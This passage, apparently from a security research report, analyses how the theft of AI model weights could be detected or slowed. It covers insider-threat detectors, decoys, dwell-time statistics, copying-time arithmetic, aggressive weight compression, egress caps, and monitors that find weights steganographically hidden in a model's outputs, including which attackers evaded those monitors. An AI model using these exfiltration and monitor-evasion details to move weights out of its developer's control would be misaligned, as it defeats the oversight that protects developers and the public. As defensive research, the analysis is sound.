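The system was also slow. It could take up to 20 days to process a month of data, and a version for everyday use scored employees once a week. That might be fast enough to catch someone who uploads documents for a year, but Larkspur's thief needed only six and a half hours.

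*Facade* (2024) describes a detector tested on a much larger company's logs, with about ten billion events a year. Analysts looking at single events would have had to check thousands a day to catch most of the targets in a simulated attack. When the system ranked people instead, ten checks a day caught three or four of the 15 attackers. It missed some because analysts had checked them by chance before they did anything wrong, and the system then did not flag them again for a week.

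Detectors can do much better when they look for something common. *ADR* (2026) describes a system that monitors AI agents at work. Of the alerts that analysts reviewed, 34 percent were real problems, 17 percent were real but harmless, and 49 percent were false. Most of the harmless ones came from the company's own security testers. The real problems were most often exposed passwords and keys, which are far more common than thieves, so alerts for weight theft are unlikely to show the same proportions.

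### Near-perfect scores on simulated staff

Because real logs are hard to get, most researchers test insider detectors on the CERT data set, which Carnegie Mellon created by simulating employees' logins, emails, file use and web browsing. *RedChronos* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to read the logs and equalled or beat earlier methods on two versions of the data set. *Chimera* (Yu, Ma and colleagues, 2025) found that existing detectors averaged an F1 score of 0.99 on CERT. F1 combines the share of thefts a detector catches with the share of its alarms that are real, and its maximum is 1.

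F1 depends heavily on how many thieves there are. The popular version 4.2 has 70 malicious users among 1,000, and *User-Based Sequential Modeling with Transformer Encoders for Insider Threat Detection* (2025) notes that it is classed as "dense" with malicious activity. A detector that flags 90 percent of those 70 users and 1 percent of the rest catches 63 thieves and raises about nine false alarms, for an F1 of 0.89. With the same two rates, the detector in the example of 5,000 staff has an F1 of 0.003.

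The simulated employees are also too predictable, with behaviour that Yu and colleagues describe as repetitive and driven by rules. *OrgForge-IT* (2026) points out that the data doesn't represent the trail a thief leaves by gathering files in several stages before taking them. The data also lacks network traffic records. These gaps are serious for weight theft, because gathering the files and sending them out are the two steps a security team would most like to detect.

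Some test methods give the detector help it wouldn't have in a real company. The detector in *Signal Decomposition Reveals Structure in Insider Threat Detection under Sparse Temporal Data* (2026) learned normal behaviour mainly from the malicious users' own honest days, but a company can't know in advance who its thieves will be. *How Benchmarks and Evaluation Protocols Shape Conclusions in Provenance-Based Intrusion Detection* (2026) reports that researchers testing intrusion detectors sometimes choose the alarm threshold after looking at the test data, or split the data at random so that the detector learns from events that happened after the ones it has to judge.

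Yu and colleagues tried to make a harder test by having language models play the staff of three small organisations for a month. Some of the simulated employees carried out attacks while doing their normal jobs. The detectors' average F1 fell from 0.99 to 0.83 on these logs, and all of them did significantly worse when conditions changed between training and testing. Even 0.83 may overstate how well the detectors would work in practice, since about a fifth of the log entries came from attacks.

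### Ways to improve the odds

A company can cut its false alarms by requiring two detectors to agree, or by watching fewer people. This table applies both ideas to the example of 5,000 staff:

| Arrangement | True alarms a year | False alarms a year | Share that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| One detector, all 5,000 staff | 18 | 12,500 | 1 in 700 |
| Two detectors must agree, and their errors are unrelated | 16 | 125 | 1 in 9 |
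| Two detectors must agree, but half of the first one's false alarms also set off the second | 16 | 6,250 | 1 in 390 |
| One detector, only 50 accounts that can read weights | 18 | 125 | 1 in 8 |
| The same 50 accounts, with 10 percent false positives | 18 | 1,250 | 1 in 70 |

Requiring alarms from two detectors greatly reduces false positives if their errors are unrelated, because two false positive rates of 1 percent multiply to 0.01 percent. In practice the errors are often related. An engineer with a deadline may work at midnight and download far more than usual, which would set off detectors for both odd hours and large downloads. The second alarm then adds little evidence of theft, because both have the same innocent cause.

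Goldberg and colleagues tried to reduce this problem by combining detectors whose scores were least alike. In most months the combination came within about 5 percent of the best single detector's AUC, which helps when nobody knows beforehand which detector will be best. *A Hybrid Insider Threat Detection Framework Combining Multi-Agent Simulation* (2026) required several kinds of evidence before raising an alarm, and cut false alarms on the CERT data from about 80 a day to about 6. The same rate would produce 32 false alarms a day with 5,000 staff instead of 1,000. The paper also wrongly describes the CERT data as coming from a real company.

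Another approach is to add up evidence about each person over time. In the example, an honest employee sets off two or three false alarms a year on average, while the thief sets off about 20 alarms. The thief would stand out clearly by the end of the year if false alarms were spread randomly across employees, but people with unusual jobs may set them off repeatedly. In the extreme case, the same 50 employees set off all 12,500 false alarms, one each per working day, and each of them would look far more suspicious than the thief.

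Waiting for a year's evidence is no use against someone who needs one night, so the evidence has to come quickly. Jung, Paxson and colleagues showed how this can work for scans in *Fast Portscan Detection Using Sequential Hypothesis Testing* (2004). Suppose that an honest visitor's attempts to connect to a machine succeed 80 percent of the time, and a scanner's only 20 percent. The test goes as follows:

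1. Start each visitor with a score of 1.
2. After a failure, multiply the score by four, because a failure is four times as likely from a scanner.
3. After a success, divide the score by four.
4. Raise an alarm when the score passes 99, which is the threshold for catching 99 percent of scanners with 1 percent false positives.

Four failures in a row bring the score to 256 and set off the alarm. On traffic from two real sites, the method needed only four or five attempts to identify a scanner. Because weight theft is rare, a company might want a much lower false positive rate, such as one in a million, which would take ten failures in a row.

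The same method could apply to permission probing, with refused requests as the failures. Larkspur's thief might have reached the threshold within minutes. But the calculation assumes that each attempt is separate evidence, and a broken script may repeat one refused request a thousand times. Jung and colleagues counted only a visitor's first attempt to reach each machine, so a company could count only the first refusal for each file or service. A thief who knows about the test can keep her score down by mixing in requests she expects to succeed.

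Watching only the accounts that can read weights seems the most practical of these changes. With 50 such accounts, the company in the example would monitor 12,500 person-days a year instead of 1.25 million and get one false alarm every two working days. An analyst could spend hours on each. The false positive rate may well be higher for these accounts, because people who work with weights often move large files. Even at 10 percent, the company would get five false alarms a day instead of the original 50.

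The list of 50 has to include automated accounts as well as people. Larkspur's thief read the weights through an automated job, so the company would have missed the thief if it had watched only its engineers' accounts. Keeping the list short is part of the defence, because every account that gains access to the weights adds person-days to check.

### Decoys

Decoys raise fewer false alarms because nobody has a legitimate reason to touch them. A fake weight file in Larkspur's registry, named like the newest model, might have set off an alarm 15 minutes after the thief got in, when she still needed more than six hours to finish. If the file held random numbers and matched the real one in size, she might even have spent the night sending out the decoy.

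Some harmless events will still set off the alarm, such as backup software copying the file or a curious new employee opening it. Suppose this happens ten times a year at the company with 5,000 staff, and the thief has a 50% chance of touching the decoy. About one alarm in 21 would then be real, compared with one in 700 for the detector, but the company would have a 50% chance of getting no warning. Nobody has published a measurement of how often weight thieves would touch a decoy, and many of RAND's experts doubted that decoys work.

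*Examining the Efficacy of Decoy-based and Psychological Cyber Deception* (Ferguson-Walter, Major and colleagues, 2021) analysed a test in which more than 130 professional security testers attacked networks, some of which contained decoy machines. The organisers told some participants that deception might be in use. Decoys impeded the attackers most when the attackers had also received that warning. A company may therefore gain something by announcing that it uses decoys, as long as it doesn't reveal where they are.

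Insiders may react differently. *Behavioral Study of Users When Interacting with Active Honeytokens* (Shabtai, Bercovitch and colleagues, 2016) examined fake database records. Software could generate fakes that people had trouble telling from real records. Telling participants about the fakes in advance didn't change their behavior, which surprised the researchers. This suggests that decoys may be better at catching dishonest employees than at deterring them.

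Both experiments used volunteers who risked nothing by getting caught, and neither involved model weights. A decoy's location also matters a great deal. Thieves tried some of hrbrmstr's decoy keys within seconds but ignored Hammouchi and Lenzini's. An intruder who has to search for the weights could easily open a decoy file, but an engineer who loads the real weights every morning has no reason to open one.

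## Calculations and experiments on how fast weights can be copied and whether it shows

An engineer with legitimate access to the weights still has to get a copy out of the company. How long this takes depends on the size of the files and the speed of the connection, and her employer controls the connection. In general, a company stops a theft if

D + R < L + t

D is the time between the first precursor and the moment someone notices it, and R is the time that person then needs to cut the thief off. L is the time from the first precursor to the start of the copying, and t is how long the copying takes. At Larkspur, L was three hours and t was three and a half hours. For the engineer, the copying may itself be the first visible sign, in which case L is zero and t is the only time available to notice the theft and stop it.

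### How long intruders go unnoticed

The best-known figures for dwell time come from the *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026) by Mandiant, a Google company that investigates break-ins for paying clients. In its 2025 cases, the median dwell time was 14 days, up from 11 the year before. The median was 122 days for both espionage cases and cases involving North Korean IT workers. Intruders who used BRICKSTORM, a hidden program installed on equipment that ordinary security software can't monitor, stayed for an average of 393 days.

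The 122 days are probably a better guide to weight theft than the 14. Many short intrusions are discovered because the intruder reveals them. In 44 percent of ransomware cases, the victim learned of the break-in from the attackers, but a weight thief has no reason to get in touch. Even 122 days may be too low, because dwell time can only be calculated for intrusions that have been found.

CrowdStrike (2026) found that in 2025 criminals took an average of 29 minutes to move from the first machine they entered to another, and the fastest took 27 seconds. In one intrusion, the intruders began taking data out within four minutes. The average covers only criminal groups that CrowdStrike observed, and the company sells software for catching intruders fast, so it has a reason to stress their speed. Still, the eight-minute intrusion on Amazon's cloud suggests that such times are realistic.

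*M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) reports that the median time between one group's break-in and its hand-off to a second group fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025. The first group now often installs the second group's tools during the break-in, so the second group can start after 22 seconds, though it may well wait for weeks. A security team that finds a minor infection can no longer assume it has hours to clean up before someone more dangerous gets access.

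Ponemon Institute's *2026 Cost of Insider Risks* (2026) reports that organisations took an average of 67 days to contain an insider incident and contained only 13 percent of incidents in under 30 days. The study covers 7,490 incidents at 354 organisations, but most of them had little to do with theft by employees. Carelessness caused 53 percent, and outsiders with stolen credentials caused another 20 percent. DTEX, which sells insider-risk software, sponsored the study. DTEX's *Insider Risk Costs Hit $19.5M USD Per Year* (2026) credits mature insider-risk programmes with reducing losses, a conclusion in which the company has a commercial interest.

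ASIS International's *Threat Actors Embrace AI* (2026) relays a much longer IBM figure of 247 days to identify and contain a breach. Part of the gap between this and Mandiant's 14 days comes from what each company measures. IBM reports the mean time until containment, which a few very long cases can pull up, while Mandiant reports the median time until discovery.

### How long the copying takes

The thief's side of the comparison is simple arithmetic:

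t = N × b ÷ (c × r)

N is the number of weights (also called parameters), b is the number of bits per weight, c is the factor by which the thief compresses the files, and r is the outgoing rate in bits per second.

A model with one trillion weights at 8 bits each takes up 8 trillion bits, or one terabyte. Copying it uncompressed at one gigabit per second takes 8,000 seconds, or about 2.2 hours. The table gives other cases, excluding compression time.

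| Outgoing rate | No compression | Sevenfold compression | Sixteenfold compression |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 gigabit per second | 2.2 hours | 19 minutes | 8 minutes |
| 100 megabits per second | 22 hours | 3.2 hours | 1.4 hours |
| 1 megabit per second | 93 days | 13 days | 6 days |

At a gigabit per second, a thief who breaks in, spends half an hour getting to a second machine and finds the weights there could finish within three hours. That is less than one percent of Mandiant's median dwell time, which measures how long intruders are in a network before they are detected.

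At a thousandth of that rate, an uncompressed copy would take 93 days, far longer than the median intrusion of 14 days. But half of Mandiant's espionage cases lasted 122 days or more, so at least half of the spies would have had time to finish if they had started copying at once.

### How small a stolen model can get

*Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* tests how far a thief could raise c. Companies already compress models to run them more cheaply, but they need the compressed model to answer quickly and well as it stands. A thief can accept a damaged copy and repair it later with some extra training. The paper's method replaces small groups of weights with the closest match from a shared list, so the stolen file mostly records which entry replaces each group.

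The main experiments used two small public models from the Qwen2 family. The scores are percentages on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam where guessing would score about 25%.

| Model | Bits per weight | MMLU score after repair |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion weights | 16 (original) | 56.5 |
| | 2.03 | 55.5 |
| | 1.15 | 54.9 |
| | 0.58 | 48.4 |
| 7 billion weights | 16 (original) | 70.5 |
| | 3.01 | 65.5 |
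| | 2.26 | 61.2 |
| | 1.5 | 48.5 |

The paper's headline claim of sixteenfold compression with little damage refers to the smaller model at 1.15 bits per weight. Going from 16 bits to 1.15 is closer to fourteenfold, and the factor depends on how many bits the model starts with. The trillion-weight model in the example uses 8 bits per weight, so shrinking it to 1.15 bits is only sevenfold compression, and copying it out at one megabit per second would take 13 days. Copying it out in 6 days would require shrinking it to half a bit per weight, which is slightly more compression than the level at which the smaller Qwen model lost eight points. Kimi K3, which already uses about four and a half bits per weight, would shrink only about fourfold at 1.15 bits.

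The larger Qwen model's score fell further, by five points at three bits per weight and 22 points at one and a half. But it also got only a twentieth of the repair training, so the comparison is biased against it. The paper argues that larger models are easier to compress. Its most striking evidence is that the method could reconstruct the weights of Llama-3-70B with very little error from a tenth of a bit each, a 160-fold reduction. But nobody tested whether that copy could still answer questions, and two models with 1.5 and 7 billion weights are weak evidence about one with trillions.

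The paper then estimates how much compression would help a thief who controls an inference server and hides the weights in answers to fake customers. It assumes a model with 1.8 trillion weights at 16 bits each and a service that sends only text. Under these assumptions, the theft takes about 6,000 days without compression and 188 days with 32-fold compression. If the owner has a 0.1 percent chance of catching the thief on any given day, compression raises the thief's chance of finishing from 0.2 percent to 83 percent.

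That result depends heavily on the daily chance of detection, which is a guess. At one percent a day, the thief's chance of finishing with a compressed model would fall to 15 percent. The paper also acknowledges that its calculation makes a busier thief no easier to catch, which seems too favorable to the thief. Compressing 16-bit weights 32-fold leaves half a bit per weight, so the stolen model would probably be worse than the original.

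Compressing the weights also takes computing work on the victim's own machines, which the estimate leaves out. An owner might notice this work before any data left, which would make the work itself a precursor, but how visible it would be is an open question.

The paper tests some defences against compression. Extra training to make a model's weights harder to compress raised the thief's costs by only 3 to 10 percent. A hidden watermark in the weights, which recorded when and where that copy had been in use, worked better. The researchers could still read it after further ordinary training, though they didn't try to remove it on purpose. Like the mark in Mistral's leaked model, it would help only after a theft.

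### Egress limits as a way to buy time

If thieves can shrink the files, the owner's best option is to lower r. An egress limit lowers r for every large transfer, even one that nobody has recognised as theft, which gives all the other alarms more time to work. It can also trigger an alarm, because a thief who tries to send data at full speed will hit the limit.

Anthropic announced such limits in May 2025 as part of its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections, which it first applied to Claude Opus 4. Its longer report on ASL-3 calls the limits preliminary and more experimental than its other controls. Setting them up had an early benefit because it forced the company to learn how data was leaving its systems. Anthropic expects the limits to become low enough that even a thief who had taken over much of the network would find it very hard to copy the weights unnoticed. It might eventually move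 the weights to networks with no outside connection.

Anthropic didn't claim that its limits were that low in 2025. It also excluded some attackers from those ASL-3 is meant to stop, including states that target the company specifically and insiders who have, or can request, access to systems that process the weights. These attackers are among the least likely to leave early signs, so slowing the removal of the weights would help most against them, but Anthropic wasn't yet promising to do that.

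The report gives no figure for the limits, which is weak evidence about how strict they are because a company has good reason to keep the number secret. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* leaves out some material, partly to avoid revealing too much about current protections to attackers.

Unlike a cap on how fast data may leave, the list of approved addresses that OpenAI described in 2024 restricts where data may go. The list would have stopped Larkspur's thief, who used an unknown address. It helps less when data can leave through a trusted system, as when OpenAI's agents reached the internet through Artifactory. By August 2026, OpenAI required its strictest safeguards for all work on its Astra models and had paused a significant number of jobs until they could move to more secure systems.

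How low would a cap have to be? Turning the formula around gives r = N × b ÷ (c × t). For the trillion-weight model, copying would outlast Mandiant's dwell times at these rates:

| Copying should take at least | Cap if the thief copies 8 bits per weight | Cap if the thief copies 1.15 bits per weight |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days (median, all cases) | 6.6 megabits per second | 0.95 megabits per second |
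| 122 days (median, espionage) | 0.76 megabits per second | 0.11 megabits per second |
| 393 days (average, BRICKSTORM) | 0.24 megabits per second | 0.03 megabits per second |

The right-hand column is the one to plan by, because a company that bases its cap on the size of its own files would overestimate its safety sevenfold.

Caps like these may be practical for a network used only to train or store a model, since researchers there mostly need to take out small things such as charts and error messages. They would not work for a popular service. In the compression paper's example, 100 million people a day each receive ten pages of text, which requires the company to send out about 280 megabits per second. If all of that traffic were stolen weights, the whole compressed model would be copied out in about 70 minutes.

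Real thieves could use only part of the traffic, but the calculation shows why a cap on total traffic isn't enough for inference. Images and video make the problem much worse because they are much larger than text. In the paper's estimate, sending each user one image a day would cut the time needed to steal the weights from 188 days to less than four. The paper therefore suggests separating the servers that hold a language model's weights from those that send out images and video, with a tight limit on the link between them.

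### Checking the answers for hidden weights

A company that can't block its model's outgoing traffic can still check what is in it. Rinberg and colleagues propose doing this by running the model twice. A language model chooses each token partly at random, but a program generates the random numbers from a starting value called the seed. If the company records the prompt, the answer and the seed, a separate, well-protected server can rerun the model and work out which token should have come at each position. A compromised server that hides data in its answers has to change some of the tokens, and the changes appear as mismatches between the recorded answer and the rerun.

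Honest servers produce mismatches too. Graphics chips don't always round numbers the same way, so the second run sometimes gives a different token. In the experiments, this left about 2 percent of tokens uncertain. The check therefore has to test whether a rounding error could plausibly explain a mismatch.

The second run takes less server time than the first, because the checking server already has the full answer and can process all of its tokens at once. The company also needs to check only a random sample of its traffic.

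Rinberg and colleagues tested the method on four public models with between 3 and 30 billion weights, using 500 prompts from real conversations with chatbots. They calculated the most information that anyone could hide in tokens the check would accept, rather than simulating a particular thief. For the largest model, this was less than 0.5 percent of the information the answers could otherwise carry, which would slow a theft by a factor of at least 200. Copying out a one-terabyte model would take more than 200 days if it could otherwise be done in one.

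This result is strong because it doesn't depend on guessing what the thief will do, but it assumes the weights can't be compressed. If the one-terabyte model stores its weights at 8 bits each, and the thief can shrink them sevenfold, the 200 days fall to about four weeks, which is still far longer than a few hours.

The false positive rate is less clear, because the abstract gives it as 10⁻², or 1 percent, and the main text gives it as 10⁻² percent, a hundred times lower. If the rate is per token, an honest 500-token answer would contain at least one flagged token about 99 percent of the time at the higher rate and about 5 percent of the time at the lower one.

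The method also assumes that nobody has tampered with the checking server or the records, that the thief can't predict which answers the server will check, and that the thief has no other way to get the weights out. Ordinary software faults can also cause mismatches, so some alarms will have nothing to do with theft. Rinberg and colleagues count catching these faults as a benefit, since the company would want to find them anyway.

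Rinberg and colleagues left open how many suspicious tokens should raise an alarm. Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026), in *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, work out an answer. (Warr, who works at Anthropic, took part in both studies.) Their monitor keeps a running score, much like the one Jung and colleagues used for port scanners:

1. Collect 250 answers from a server known to be honest, and use them to estimate how often various kinds of mismatch occur.
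2. Start the score at 1.
3. After each new answer, raise the score if suspicious mismatches are turning up more often than honest running would explain, and otherwise lower it or leave it alone.
4. Raise an alarm when the score reaches 200.

As long as the service stays the same as during the first step, the chance that an honest server will set off the alarm is at most one percent, however long the monitor runs. This guarantee is much more useful than a false positive rate per token, because small rates add up over months of traffic.

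The researchers tried the monitor on four public models with between 3 and 32 billion weights. For each model and type of attack, they built 1,000 sequences of 250 answers. The less informed of two simulated attackers set off the alarm in every sequence, after a median of 6 to 14 answers depending on the model. No honest sequence set it off. No answer was longer than 512 tokens, so this attacker had typically leaked fewer than 1,000 bits by the time of the alarm. Even the compressed trillion-weight model contains more than a trillion bits.

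Better-informed attackers were harder to catch, and in six of twelve settings the monitor raised no alarm within 250 answers.

The leaks that escaped notice carried no more than a few hundredths of a bit per token. At such rates, a thief would need tens of trillions of tokens to extract the compressed trillion-weight model. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues point out that a slow leak is still fast enough to steal small secrets. The key to an encrypted copy of the weights would be one such secret.

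For comparison, they turned the earlier method into a simple alarm that goes off at the first token in the method's most serious category. This alarm flagged at least 98 percent of honest sequences and never caught the less informed attacker. Rinberg and colleagues never proposed that rule, so the result doesn't undermine their calculation of how much could leak. But it suggests that a company would have to combine evidence from many answers to use the method.

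The perfect record on honest traffic is weaker evidence than 1,000 independent sequences per model would be, because all the sequences for a model reuse the same 250 test answers. The servers also handled one request at a time. Commercial servers handle many at once, which often causes rounding differences and would probably produce more mismatches in honest answers. Even in the test, between 41 and 87 percent of honest answers contained at least one mismatch.

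A company would also have to repeat the first step whenever its model, hardware or customers' habits changed, which could happen often at a frontier developer. Each time, it would need to be sure that no intruder was already on the server, which is hard when espionage dwell times are four months. The one percent applies to each monitor separately, so a company with a monitor on each of 10,000 servers could expect up to 100 false alarms between one calibration and the next.

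### When a warning leaves time to act

Suppose a security team needs one hour to cut off a thief after the first visible sign, in line with OpenAI's two half-hour targets. The table applies this assumption to Larkspur and to some hypothetical thefts of the trillion-weight model. The fast intruder reaches the weights as quickly as the November 2025 intruder gained administrator privileges.

| Case | First sign to start of copying | Copying | Is an hour fast enough? |
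|---|---|---|---|
| Larkspur's thief, no limit | 3 hours | 3.5 hours | Yes |
| Fast intruder, 1 gigabit per second, sevenfold compression | 8 minutes | 19 minutes | No |
| The same intruder, limit of 1 megabit per second | 8 minutes | 13 days | Yes |
| Insider with access, 1 gigabit per second, no compression | None | 2.2 hours | Only if the copying itself raises an alarm |

The fast case somewhat understates how long a theft would take because it leaves out the time needed to compress the files. But it shows when precursors stop being useful to human responders. If an intruder needs only half an hour from start to finish, a refused request at the beginning can help only if it triggers an automatic block, and companies will hesitate to block accounts automatically because tired engineers also make requests that get refused. With the limit in place, staff could investigate the same refused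 request on Monday morning and still be in time.

Precursors therefore help most when thieves have to look around first and the company responds within an hour. They help little against an insider who knows where the weights are, or a state that has learned the layout from a supplier. In those cases the owner has to rely on the copying being slow enough for someone to notice. Even then the owner has to be paying attention, as OpenAI showed when it did not use the two weeks it had before the July breach.

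The owner also has to keep its logs long enough. Kutscher warns that many companies delete theirs after 90 days, so they cannot find out how a year-long intrusion began. If a slow theft of weights took 200 days and a company with that policy noticed it near the end, it would already have deleted at least the first three months of logs, along with any record of the probing that came before.

None of this slows down someone who carries the weights out by hand. At 1.15 bits each, a trillion weights take up 144 gigabytes, which fits on a memory stick. The compression study and both output-checking studies do not cover physical theft. Anthropic's ASL-3 report describes a control under which an employee who needs access to the weights must log in with a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval, and the access then expires. This could help because the request is itself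 a precursor, from an insider who would otherwise leave none.
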